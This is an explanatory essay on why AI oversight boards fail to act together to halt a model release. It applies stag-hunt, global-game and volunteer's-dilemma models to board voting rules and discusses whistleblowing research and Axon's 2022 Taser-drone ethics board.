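# Why AI oversight boards fail to act together on halting a deployment

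## What a joint decision to halt an AI system involves

An AI oversight board is any group, inside or outside a company, that reviews AI systems and advises or decides on whether to halt them. Halting a system means stopping, delaying or withdrawing its release or use. The board's members may be company directors, staff, people from partner companies, outside experts or regulators. The board can let a release go ahead even when most members would prefer to stop it, because each is waiting for someone else to object.

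In a hypothetical case, a five-person committee at an AI company must decide by Friday whether to release a new model. The head of product chairs the committee, and the other members are the head of safety, a company lawyer, an engineer from the partner firm that will sell the model, and an outside professor of computer security. Late test results suggest that the model helps people write malicious software more often than its predecessor did, and a fix would take six weeks. The release goes ahead unless three members vote against it. The head of safety, the lawyer and the professor all have doubts, but none of them has told the others. On Friday the chair asks whether anyone has concerns, nobody speaks, and the company releases the model.

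This was a coordination failure if each of the three would have voted for a halt had they known the other two would. The story doesn't show whether that was the case. It depends on what the three wanted, what they expected of each other, and what the committee could do.

### Who sits on a board and what power it has

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) break a board's design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making (including whether decisions bind the company), and resources. Most of the boards they looked at have ten to twenty members. They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise.

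A board's legal structure affects both what its members know and how safely they can object. A board of employees knows the company from the inside and gets information easily, but management can dissolve it, and its members have less protection from repercussions when they push for something unpopular. A board that is a separate legal entity is more independent, and a contract can require the company to follow its decisions. But such a board has to rely on public information and whatever the company chooses to share.

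Boards hold three kinds of power, and the weakest is advice. Microsoft's Aether committee, for example, advises the company's leadership on AI. An advisory board has some leverage, since it can publish its view and its members can resign in public. But in *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) do not count warning, auditing or recommending as control, which for them includes being able to prevent or interrupt an action while that can still change the outcome.

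According to Schuett and colleagues, the only ethics board with a binding vote in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram and has no say over model releases. If a company disobeys a binding vote, the worst legal consequence it faces is liability for breach of contract, and the contract may let the directors override the board.

When each board member holds a veto, one refusal is enough to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where the launch team asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The person who refuses doesn't have to persuade anyone else. If the veto belongs to the board as a body and requires a majority, a member who wants to stop the release still needs enough others to agree.

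A board's decision rule determines how votes or objections turn into a halt. It covers the number of votes needed and whether members vote openly or secretly, in turn or at once. These details can decide the outcome. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if seven attend and the rule counts only those present, four are enough. Schuett and colleagues point out that some members abstain because they mildly disapprove but don't want to oppose openly. If a halt needs a majority of the whole board, such an abstention has the same effect as a vote to ship. They warn that too high a majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction. When a release goes ahead by default, that bias favours release.

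*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. It found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The companies may have clearer rules internally. If they don't, a committee member may not know whether an objection counts as a vote.

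### Other reasons why nobody objected

Perhaps the lawyer, one of the three doubters, read the test results, worried about them for an hour, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. In that case the committee had an honest disagreement, and the larger side, which wanted to ship, may have been wrong. A missed halt (failing to stop a system that was not safe enough) can result from bad judgment as easily as from silence, and a false halt (stopping a system that was safe enough) has drawbacks too. Schuett and colleagues call assessing such risks extremely difficult, partly because nobody has settled what level of risk is acceptable, so sincere people will often disagree.

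Or perhaps the lawyer thought the model was dangerous but didn't want a halt because of a conflict of interest, a large holding of company shares that would lose value if the launch was delayed. Telling the lawyer that two colleagues were ready to object would not have changed that.

Now suppose the three members who favor a halt speak up on Friday, the committee votes three to two to halt, and the chief executive releases the model anyway. The members coordinated, but the company ignored them. A critic who sees only the release might say the board failed to act in all of these cases. A secret ballot might get a silent committee to vote for a halt, but it wouldn't make the company comply.

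### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

The stag hunt is game theory's standard model for people who would all act if they could count on each other. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a deer only by staying together, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) sets the value of hunting hare at 3 whatever the other hunter does, hunting deer together at 4, and hunting deer alone at 0. Both hunting deer and both hunting hare are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching if the other doesn't, but both do better hunting deer. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects 2 from hunting deer and 3 from hunting hare, and so hunts hare. Rational players can reach the better outcome, but only if they have some trust in each other.

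The prisoner's dilemma looks similar to a stag hunt but works differently. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, explains the difference with two men in a rowing boat. In the stag hunt, they sit side by side with one oar each. One man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row if the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each man has his own pair of oars and both are very tired. They would like to get home, but each prefers not to row whatever the other does, so they spend the night on the wrong shore.

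Both games fit a two-member board that can halt a system only if both members choose to. The numbers below are one member's payoffs.

| The member's choice | Stag hunt: colleague objects | Stag hunt: colleague stays silent | Prisoner's dilemma: colleague objects | Prisoner's dilemma: colleague stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A halt is worth 3 to each member. A member who objects alone stops nothing and loses 2 in goodwill. The games differ only in the payoff to a member who stays loyal to management while a colleague objects. In the prisoner's dilemma, management rewards that member, say with a promotion worth 4.

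In the stag hunt, a member's best choice depends on *p*, the probability they assign to the colleague objecting. Objecting yields 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and silence yields 0, so objecting is better when *p* is above 0.4. If the loss from objecting alone rises from 2 to 6, *p* has to exceed two thirds, and a member who thinks the odds are even would now keep quiet, even though their opinion of the model hasn't changed. A believable promise, "I'll object if you do", is enough to get both members to object in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, silence is better whatever the colleague does (4 against 3 if the colleague objects, and 0 against −2 if the colleague stays silent), so a member who believes the promise still does better by staying silent and taking the promotion, unless something changes the payoffs.

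Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, divide the pull away from cooperation into "fear" and "greed". Fear is the loss from cooperating alone instead of holding back with everyone else, and greed is the gain from abandoning a partner who cooperates, both as a fraction of the full range of payoffs. For the stag hunt in the table, fear is 0.4 and greed is −0.6. For the prisoner's dilemma, they are about 0.33 and 0.17. Because both games involve fear, evidence that board members were frightened doesn't show which game they were in. That also depends on whether they would have gained by abandoning a colleague who spoke up.

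*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction for groups of AI agents between miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to do so. Real boards have some of both problems. The three doubters want the same halt, but each would rather someone else raised it first.

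A prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to solve than a stag hunt, is a serious possibility between companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race in which each company gains speed by spending less on safety. If all of them do it, they end up in roughly the same positions as before, with riskier systems. A committee's members can therefore be in a stag hunt with one another while their company is in a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals, and trust among the members does not solve the problem with rivals.

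### Why members wait for each other

The −2 in the table represents first-mover fear, a member's expectation that they will suffer personally if they break with the group's consent to a release before others do. For example, a head of safety who has already held up one launch this year expects that objecting alone will reduce their influence over the next one. This fear would be much weaker if two other members objected too, which distinguishes it from simply not wanting a halt.

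Some of what a member risks by objecting may come from institutional incentives, the rewards and penalties attached to the member's position, such as pay, equity, reappointment, legal duty and liability. For example, a committee member's contract may be up for renewal by the executive who wants the launch. These incentives don't all push the same way. A member whose shares rise when the model ships gains from staying silent whatever colleagues do, which is a conflict of interest. A boss who would dismiss one objector but could hardly dismiss three creates first-mover fear. A legal duty to report danger may push a member towards speaking.

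Several proposals try to reduce the personal risk of opposing a deployment. Schuett and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to remove board members over the substance of their decisions. They also prefer indirect funding, because a company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage. Rosenbacke and colleagues want people who challenge a decision to have pay and promotion prospects that don't depend on whether it goes through. They point to Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker on the line may pull to stop the factory without being punished.

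Members can also face social pressure, the discomfort of displeasing colleagues or standing apart from them, even when no pay or post is at stake. The professor in the committee of five has no shares and doesn't need the seat, but may still dislike being the one outsider who holds up a launch that four pleasant colleagues have worked on for months.

A joint decision also depends on what the members know about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all arrive knowing that their teacher will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Yet nobody has learned anything new about the teacher. On the committee of five, all three doubters could email their doubts to the chair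 and be no better off, because they still wouldn't know about each other's doubts.

Asking board members privately whether they would support a halt may not get them to act together. Liddell and DeDeo (2015), in *Common Knowledge on Networks*, model a hunter who asks each possible companion separately, hears enough of them say yes, and sets out. The hunter wrongly assumes that the others know what the hunter knows, and may end up hunting alone. Suppose the head of safety asks the lawyer on Wednesday and the professor on Thursday, and both would vote for a halt if two others did. Unless each hears about the other, each can count only two votes, their own and the head of safety's, and the head of safety may still be the only one to speak on Friday. One remedy Liddell and DeDeo describe is to gather the group and have everyone declare their willingness face to face. On a board, somebody would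 first have to call that meeting, so the same problem arises at an earlier step.

A focal signal can do that job without a volunteer. It is a public event or agreed threshold from which every member can tell that it is time to act and that the others know it too. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s asked students where in New York they would meet a stranger they could not contact. In Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), he recalled that a large share chose the clock at Grand Central Station's information desk, where students of the time met their dates. Later students almost never gave that answer. So a signal works only among people who read it the same way, and a vague one ("serious concerns") probably won't. Stock exchanges avoid this problem by halting trading at a price level fixed in advance. The committee of five could similarly adopt a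 rule, months earlier, that a certain score on the malicious-software test triggers a vote on halting.

### Three tests for a coordination failure

Private agreement on a halt requires that enough members want a halt to satisfy the decision rule, which might mean three of five or just one. A shared worry about a model isn't enough, since people can have that worry and still want to ship it. Messages from before the decision are better evidence of agreement than interviews from after it, because many people remember having had doubts once a release has gone badly.

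The best sign that board members held back because they didn't want to object alone is that they speak up once someone else does, as when one member objects and two others follow within the hour. Members who stay silent even when there are clearly enough votes to halt the deployment probably have another reason, and the obvious possibility is a conflict of interest.

When a board orders a halt, the company may comply, stall, or replace the board. Where no board has ever used the power, no one knows whether the company would comply, and Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested authority to stop "a claim, not a fact". Doubt about the board's power can also make it harder to tell whether members held back because they had no allies. Members who expect the chief executive to overrule them have little reason to speak, and from outside their silence looks the same as fear of speaking first. More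 allies on the committee would not help them unless numbers made the halt harder to overrule.

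## A model of five members and five voting rules

In the two-member stag hunt, a member does better to object when the chance that the colleague objects is above 0.4, but the game doesn't determine that chance. Economists solve this problem with a global game, a model in which no player knows exactly how much is at stake and each has a slightly different private estimate of it. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993. Others have since applied it to bank runs and currency attacks, where each person wants to act only if enough others do. It also fits a board voting on a halt.

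### Building the game

Suppose the committee of five rates danger on a scale from 0 to 10. Each member studies the test results alone and forms a private reading, which is the true danger plus a small personal error. All five then decide at the same time whether to back a halt, and the halt happens if at least *m* of them do.

A member who backs a halt earns *v* if it succeeds and loses *c* if it fails, while a member who stays silent earns 0. The loss *c* quantifies first-mover fear. Both *v* and *c* must vary with the danger, so that at some high readings a member would speak whatever the others did, and at some low readings the member never would. A simple choice is *v* = danger − 2 and *c* = 8 − danger. When the danger is below 2, a member loses by backing even a successful halt, because the AI model was nearly harmless. When it is above 8, *c* is negative, so a member gains from having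 objected even if the release goes ahead.

When the danger is between 2 and 8, all five members gain if they all back a halt. Under any rule that requires two or more votes, a member who backs a halt alone loses. If the members knew the danger exactly, everyone backing a halt and everyone staying silent would both be equilibria, and the theory couldn't predict which would occur.

Private readings remove this ambiguity. Under majority rule, with errors of about half a point, a member who reads 8.5 speaks whatever the others do. A member who reads 7.9 would lose only 0.1 if the halt failed and gain 5.9 if it succeeded, and there is a fair chance that two colleagues read above 8, so this member speaks too. Everyone can work that out, so a member who reads 7.8 can count on anyone at 7.9 or above to speak, and also speaks. The same reasoning continues down the scale. It also works upwards from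 the bottom. A member who reads 2.1 would gain only 0.1 from a successful halt, thinks it quite likely that several colleagues read below 2, and stays silent. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, above which members speak and below which they stay silent.

A member exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between the two. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that this member treats every possible number of other supporters as equally likely. With *n* members there are *n* possibilities, from 0 to *n* − 1 others. The halt succeeds if at least *m* − 1 others back it, which covers *n* − *m* + 1 of the possibilities, and it fails in the remaining *m* − 1. So speaking pays on average when (*n* − *m* + 1)*v* is larger than (*m* − 1)*c*, or

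*v*/*c* > (*m* − 1)/(*n* − *m* + 1).

For a board of five, the five possible voting rules give these results:

| Votes required to halt | Chance that enough others speak, for a member at the cutoff | *v*/*c* must exceed | Danger at which members start to speak in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any member can veto) | 5 in 5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 in 5 | 1/4 | 3.2 |
| 3 (majority) | 3 in 5 | 2/3 | 4.4 |
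| 4 | 2 in 5 | 3/2 | 5.6 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 1 in 5 | 4 | 6.8 |

Suppose the true danger is 4 and the errors are tiny. All five members would gain from a successful halt. They all speak under the two-vote rule, but requiring one more vote, as majority rule does, is enough to keep all of them silent. This is purely a coordination failure, because each member has read the results correctly and they all agree.

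The formula also applies to the two-member stag hunt, where both members had to object. With *n* = 2 and *m* = 2, the ratio must exceed 1. A halt worth 3 meets this condition when the loss is 2, but not when the loss is 6.

### Why every number of supporters is equally likely

Colleagues speak if their readings are above the cutoff. So for a member whose own reading is exactly at the cutoff, the number of other supporters is the number of colleagues with higher readings. Each of the five readings is the true danger plus an error from the same distribution. The member doesn't know the error in their own reading, so they can't tell where it ranks among the five. Each rank has a one in five chance, so each possible number of colleagues with higher readings, from zero to four, also has a one in five chance.

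Morris and Shin prove this for any number of players. If *F*(*e*) is the chance that an error falls below *e*, and *f*(*e*) is its density, then the chance that exactly *k* of the *n* − 1 colleagues read higher is

∫ C(*n* − 1, *k*) · *F*(*e*)^(*n*−1−*k*) · (1 − *F*(*e*))^*k* · *f*(*e*) d*e* = 1/*n*,

where C(*n* − 1, *k*) counts the ways of choosing *k* colleagues. The answer is 1/*n* whatever shape the errors take.

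A member who knows nothing about the others should not treat them as independent coin tosses, because whether each colleague reads higher than the member depends partly on the member's own error. If that error is very low, all four colleagues probably read higher, and if it is very high, probably none do. These extreme outcomes are therefore more likely than they would be with coin tosses. Four coin tosses all come up heads only one time in 16, so treating colleagues that way would raise the threshold for *v*/*c* under unanimity from 4 to 15.

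The argument also requires that the member have no strong view, before seeing the results, about how dangerous new models tend to be. If high danger is rare, a member who reads 4.4 should suspect that the reading is too high and expect colleagues to read lower. Morris and Shin show that these prior beliefs matter less as the errors shrink, because a precise reading outweighs them.

Members away from the cutoff have different beliefs about how many others will speak. Under majority rule, for example, a member who reads 7 expects nearly everyone to speak. But Morris and Shin point out that this member would make the same choice by pretending that all numbers of supporters were equally likely. So people can behave as the model predicts without working through the long chain of reasoning behind it.

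The other assumptions are simple to state but harder to satisfy. Members have the same payoffs and vote simultaneously, unlike committees whose members vote in turn. Speaking never becomes less attractive when more colleagues speak or when the danger is higher. A member with equal-likelihood beliefs is indifferent between speaking and staying silent at the cutoff and nowhere else.

Private readings also have to carry enough weight relative to public information. This may be the hardest condition for an AI oversight board to meet, since its members usually get the same test report. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists among the main criticisms of the approach that good public information can bring back several equilibria. If committee members hear the same alarming score read aloud, they may all speak or all stay silent, and we can't tell which from the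 table. The table is most useful for boards whose members see the same facts but judge them separately.

### Colleagues who must back a warning

Hospitals have a similar problem when a doctor or nurse reports a danger and management looks to see whether colleagues agree. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models this for Britain's National Health Service as a global game with a large number of colleagues. Management takes up the report only if at least a share *s*\* of them support it. Each colleague has a private reading of how severe the problem is, and supports the report if the reading is above

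(1/*B*)[*k* + *φH* + (*s*\*/(1 − *s*\*))*Δ*].

*B* is the credit a colleague gains, per unit of severity, for having backed a report that management accepts. *k* is the direct burden of giving support, in time and friction. *φH* is the harm a witness risks because giving evidence draws attention to the witness's own conduct. *Δ* is how much better off a colleague is for having stayed silent if management rejects the report. It includes the loss of reputation the colleague avoids and the favour management shows to those who stayed silent, less the risk that someone later exposes the silence.

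The fraction *s*\*/(1 − *s*\*) comes from the same equal-likelihood step as the board's formula. A colleague at the cutoff considers every share of supporters from 0 to 100% equally likely, so the chance of reaching *s*\* is 1 − *s*\*. The fraction rises steeply as *s*\* increases. With *B* = 1, *k* = 1, *φH* = 1 and *Δ* = 2, colleagues support a report once severity reaches 2.5 if management requires support from 20% of them, 4 if it requires half, and 10 if it requires 80%.

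The reporter's punishment is not part of this formula and affects only the reporter's own decision. In Ercole's model, a reporter speaks if the chance of success is above (*P* + *c*)/(*b* + *P*), where *P* is the punishment for a rejected report, *c* the personal cost of reporting and *b* the benefit of an accepted report. With a benefit of 4, a cost of 1 and a punishment of 6, the reporter needs a 70% chance of success. Without punishment, 25% is enough. Legal protection therefore leads to more reports, but colleagues face the same costs as before, and management may accept no more reports than it used to. Ercole argues that this is why three decades of British reforms, which mostly protect the reporter, have not stopped the scandals.

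A promise to protect whoever objects first would have the same gap on an AI oversight board. If the head of safety is protected from dismissal but the lawyer and the professor aren't, the second and third votes are no easier to get. But protecting every member lowers *c* for all of them. Schuett and colleagues propose this kind of protection, a bar on removing members over their decisions.

Ercole's main remedy is an amnesty for colleagues who voluntarily support a report, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members who confess. It sets *H* to zero for supporters, which lowers the cutoff by *φH*/*B*. An AI company might need something similar for a member who approved an earlier version of the model and would now have to explain why. In the numerical example, though, the amnesty lowers the cutoff by 1 in every case, from 2.5 to 1.5, from 4 to 3, and from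 10 to 9. Where management wants 80% support, reducing that requirement to 50% would lower the cutoff by 6. Amnesty looks most useful where witnesses have a lot to hide and a report needs support from only a few of them.

Ercole chose the model's assumptions to match what public inquiries had found, and says that usable data for estimating them don't exist, so none of these numbers are measurements. The inquiries do offer some support. At Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust where staff warnings had gone unheeded for years, the announcement of a public inquiry prompted many people to testify. Ercole attributes this to the announcement making it common knowledge that the truth would come out, but witnesses may simply have come forward because they finally had someone to talk to.

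### When one objection is enough

The table's apparent case for giving every member a veto depends on the assumption that silent members gain nothing when somebody else stops the release. Under that assumption, the value that *v*/*c* must exceed falls to zero. In reality a halt protects everyone, including members who stayed silent, so a member with a veto may think that one of the others will surely use theirs.

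The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone gains *b* if at least one person acts, and anyone who acts loses *K*. If all *n* people wait with the same probability *q*, each must be indifferent between acting, which yields *b* − *K*, and waiting, which yields *b* unless all the others wait too. So *b* − *K* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which gives *q* = (*K*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or (*K*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

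If the cost of acting is half the benefit, a single person would always act. Two people each act half of the time, and nobody acts in 25% of cases. Five people each act only 16% of the time, and nobody acts in 42% of cases. Giving more members the power to order a halt alone can therefore make a halt less likely.

More information about allies has opposite effects in the two games. Suppose the professor learns that the lawyer is also worried. Under majority rule, this makes the professor more willing to speak, because there may now be enough votes to halt the deployment. If each member has a veto, the professor may leave the objection to the lawyer. Members speaking up once somebody else does is therefore a sign of coordination failure. It would not appear in a volunteer's dilemma, because one objector is enough to halt the deployment.

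The volunteer's dilemma also has a different remedy, because it has other equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the rest rely on that person. A charter could pick that person, for instance by making the head of safety responsible for ordering a halt when the malicious-software score passes a set level. When silent members share the benefit, rules that require two, three or four votes can create both problems, because a member may fear that too few others will speak or hope that enough will. Under unanimity, no member can free-ride, because one silent member blocks the halt.

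### False halts and missed halts

So far a halt has been something that every member would want if the others did. But members also make mistakes, and a rule that makes halts easy makes false halts easy too. Suppose each of five members raises the alarm about 70% of dangerous models and, by mistake, about 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent and they vote as they see it, the rules compare as follows:

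| Votes required to halt | Safe models halted by mistake | Dangerous models halted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 8% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

Which rule is best depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each mistake is. Suppose ten in every hundred models are dangerous. Lowering the requirement from three votes to two adds about 6.6 false halts and prevents 1.3 missed ones, so it is worthwhile if a missed halt is at least five times as bad as a false one. Going from two votes to one adds about 30 false halts and prevents 0.3 missed ones, so a missed halt would have to be about a hundred times as bad. That could be true if a false halt means a six-week delay and a missed one means a catastrophe, but it probably isn't true for most product launches.

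First-mover fear weakens a majority rule much more than a veto. If half of the members who see a problem keep quiet, each member speaks up about only 35% of dangerous models. A majority then stops 24% of them instead of 84%, while a veto still stops 88%. This calculation takes the silence as given, but with a veto some members would also be waiting for each other to object. Shared errors can also remove the differences between the rules. In the extreme case, where all five members rely on the same flawed test and are always right or wrong together, every rule gives the same result as a single member, with 10% false halts and 70% detection.

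The 41% in the first row is an example of the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, whoever errs most in its favour decides for the group, so the group takes the step too often. With five members whose errors follow a normal distribution, the highest reading is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the truth, and under a veto rule that reading determines the outcome. One remedy is for each member to demand stronger evidence before acting alone than they would if the board had no other members.

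The curse applies to releases as well. If a halt requires unanimity, any one member can block it, so the least worried member decides whether the model is released. The same is true of five companies that each have a similar model and can release it without asking the others.

Unanimity nearly eliminates false halts, as in the table's last row, only if members vote according to what they have seen. The political scientist Timothy Feddersen and the economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that sensible jurors wouldn't do this under a unanimity rule. Suppose a board member has seen nothing wrong with a model. If a halt needs all five votes, this member's vote matters only when the other four have voted to halt. If those four voted honestly, the five members' combined evidence is about 800 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe ((0.7/0.1)⁴ × (0.3/0.9)), so the member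 should vote to halt too.

If everyone reasons like this, a vote for a halt is weaker evidence of danger, and in equilibrium, members who saw nothing wrong vote for a halt some of the time. If safe and dangerous models are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, they do so 64% of the time. Unanimity then halts 14% of safe models and 57% of dangerous ones. Majority rule does better on both counts, halting about 2% of safe models and 85% of dangerous ones by the same calculation.

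Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume that voters all want the right decision and lose nothing by being on the losing side. Under unanimity, fear of a failed objection discourages votes for a halt, so a member with a lot to lose may stay silent even when the reasoning above favors voting for one. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument also weakens if the board discusses its evidence honestly before voting, since members then don't have to guess what the others saw. But both their argument and the fear of a failed objection count against requiring unanimity for a halt.

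### Why private assurances fall short

Members who don't want to vote to halt alone could ask each other before the vote. Computer scientists call the difficulty with this the coordinated attack problem. *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) explains it with two generals on separate hills. They win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy might capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn". The second receives it but knows that the first can't be sure of that, so he sends a confirmation. Now the second general can't be sure that the confirmation arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of "A knows that B knows", but no number of messages produces common knowledge. If each general insists on being certain that the other will attack, they never attack, even when every message gets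 through.

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein added probabilities and payoffs to the story, in what he called the electronic mail game. In a version with two board members, a head of safety and a lawyer, a model is probably safe but may be dangerous, and the head of safety finds out which. If it is dangerous, the head of safety's computer automatically emails the lawyer, the lawyer's computer confirms, the first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Both members gain if they object together to a dangerous model, and anyone who objects alone loses at least as much as they would have gained.

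A lawyer who has received nothing thinks the model is probably safe and stays silent. If the head of safety knows that the model is dangerous but has received no confirmation, either the first email got lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the reply got lost (1% of the remaining 99%). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case the lawyer is silent. Since the loss from objecting alone is at least as large as the gain from objecting together, the head of safety stays silent too. The same reasoning applies to a lawyer who got the first email but no second one, and so on through any number of messages, so neither objects even after twenty confirmations, when both know that the model is dangerous.

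Most people would surely object by then, and there are two reasons to doubt that the result carries over to real boards. First, experiments suggest that people follow "I think that you think" reasoning for about three levels at most, whereas this argument may need dozens. Second, the usual definition of common knowledge is probably too strict. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) note in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that under that definition even a handshake doesn't make a deal common knowledge, because the two people don't perceive it at exactly the same instant. Their looser definition allows people to learn something at different times, so a letter that takes hours can create common knowledge if it is certain to arrive. Even under this definition, the messages in the electronic mail game don't create common knowledge, because they can get lost.

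A board can tolerate slow replies, but it has a bigger problem when a member can't tell whether an assurance will hold. The lawyer may have written "I share your concern" out of politeness, or may have changed their mind since Wednesday. The face-to-face declarations that Liddell and DeDeo describe would remove more of this doubt.

Who talks to whom can matter even when everyone is honest. In Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang's *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026), people share their private evidence with neighbours, neighbours' neighbours and so on, then choose whether to take a risky action that benefits them only if their direct neighbours take it too. If they stand in a long line and the action requires high confidence, nobody ever takes it, however much evidence each has collected. Each person's neighbour has seen one piece of evidence that they haven't, and the worry about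 that piece passes down the line. On a two-dimensional grid, neighbours differ by many pieces, which average out, so people can coordinate. The proof is for infinitely large networks, so for a committee of five it is at most an analogy for what happens when members pass doubts from person to person and never raise them in a meeting.

Open discussion also has limits. In a two-person investment game, Morris and Shin find that truthful talk can lead both players to the best outcome as long as neither gains when the other takes the risk alone. If they do gain, each wants to persuade the other to take the risk, and neither can trust what the other says. A board member who hopes a colleague will object instead has the same reason to exaggerate.

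### Tests on students and on language models

Researchers can test the predictions of global games in a laboratory. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 15, choose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 20 or 50 points. The risky option paid *Y* points, a random number between 10 and 90, if enough players chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher *Y* was, the fewer players were needed. In some sessions everyone saw *Y*, and in others each player saw a private number within 10 points of it. An earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the set-up in detail.

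As the theory predicts, nearly all the students switched from safe to risky at some threshold, and the thresholds rose with the safe payment. The exact numbers fit less well. In the main version of the game with a safe payment of 20 and private numbers, the predicted threshold was about 42, and groups switched at 44 on average. With a safe payment of 50, the predicted threshold was 66, and they switched at about 55. At 55, the gamble makes sense only for someone who is over 90% sure that enough others will join. Equal-likelihood beliefs would give 60%, so these students were far more confident that others would join than the model assumes.

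Experience may explain some of that. Each group played eight rounds of ten decisions at each safe payment and saw the results after every round. Groups that started with the 50-point version, where fewer players had to join, took the risk about 5 points earlier when they moved to the 20-point version. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that early success may have taught them to trust the group. A board that has already stopped a minor release together might find a major one easier to stop, but many boards will face their first serious halt without that experience.

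Students behaved much the same whether they saw the same number or private ones. With shared information, their thresholds were about 2.5 points lower, so groups took the joint risk slightly more often, but they were no less predictable. This is mildly reassuring, because theorists worry about the several equilibria that public information allows, and these didn't make behaviour erratic. However, in a coordination experiment by Fehr and Heinemann, random signals with no bearing on the payoffs steered players' choices if the signals were public and easy to notice. A test score that everyone on a board has agreed to watch might also steer the members' choices, even if it measures danger poorly.

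In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of communication affect cooperation among language models. They put five copies of the same model in a group, gave each copy 20 tokens a round, and let it contribute any number to a common pool, which they multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Averaged over six models, the copies cooperated 59% of the time without messages, 70% with private messages only, and 92% with public messages or with both public and private ones. Grok 3's cooperation rose from 4.5% without messages to 95% with public messages.

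This fits the idea that open statements work better than private assurances, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Any payment above zero counted as cooperation. Each condition had five trials, and the paper gives no margins of error. Results for individual models also varied a lot between experiments. Without messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 55.5% of the time in this experiment and 96% in another with the same basic set-up, so its fall to 31.5% with private messages could be partly chance.

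The game also differs from a board's problem because it is a many-player prisoner's dilemma. A copy that contributes one token gets back only 0.32 of a token, so contributing nothing is best for each copy whatever the others do. The messages therefore had to overcome greed as well as fear.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about company directors. The copies had instructions to maximise their own earnings and had no careers, shares or legal duties. They also played 20 rounds, so a copy that broke its word in one round could lose the others' cooperation in the next. But a director who promises to back a halt and then stays silent may never face the same vote again.

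## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone, 2022

Axon makes the Taser electric-shock weapon and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. In May 2022 its AI Ethics Board voted eight to four against a Taser drone, unlike the imaginary committee of five, which let a release through because nobody objected. Less than three weeks later, Axon announced a more ambitious version of the drone. Nine board members then resigned together, and Axon paused the project.

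Axon set up the board in 2018 for expert guidance on AI products for the police. The first members included computer scientists, a law professor, privacy specialists, a police chief and a sheriff. The board could only advise, but Axon sometimes listened. In 2019 the company kept facial recognition off its body cameras on the board's advice, and it later withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

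### A year of review

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could mount on drones and robots. The board spent more than a year on the proposal, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), which the nine former members wrote with the Policing Project at New York University.

The board narrowed the question to the use it found most persuasive, which was giving officers an alternative to a gun when they face an armed person. Officers often resort to a gun in that situation because a Taser reaches 25 feet at most, and a drone might let them use a Taser from a safe distance. Members then designed the pilot they would want to see. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before it could be used, and a human would make every decision to fire. Local legislators would have to authorize the drones, and Axon could disable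 them if a police force misused them. After designing the pilot, the board voted on whether Axon should run it, assuming the company adopted every safeguard.

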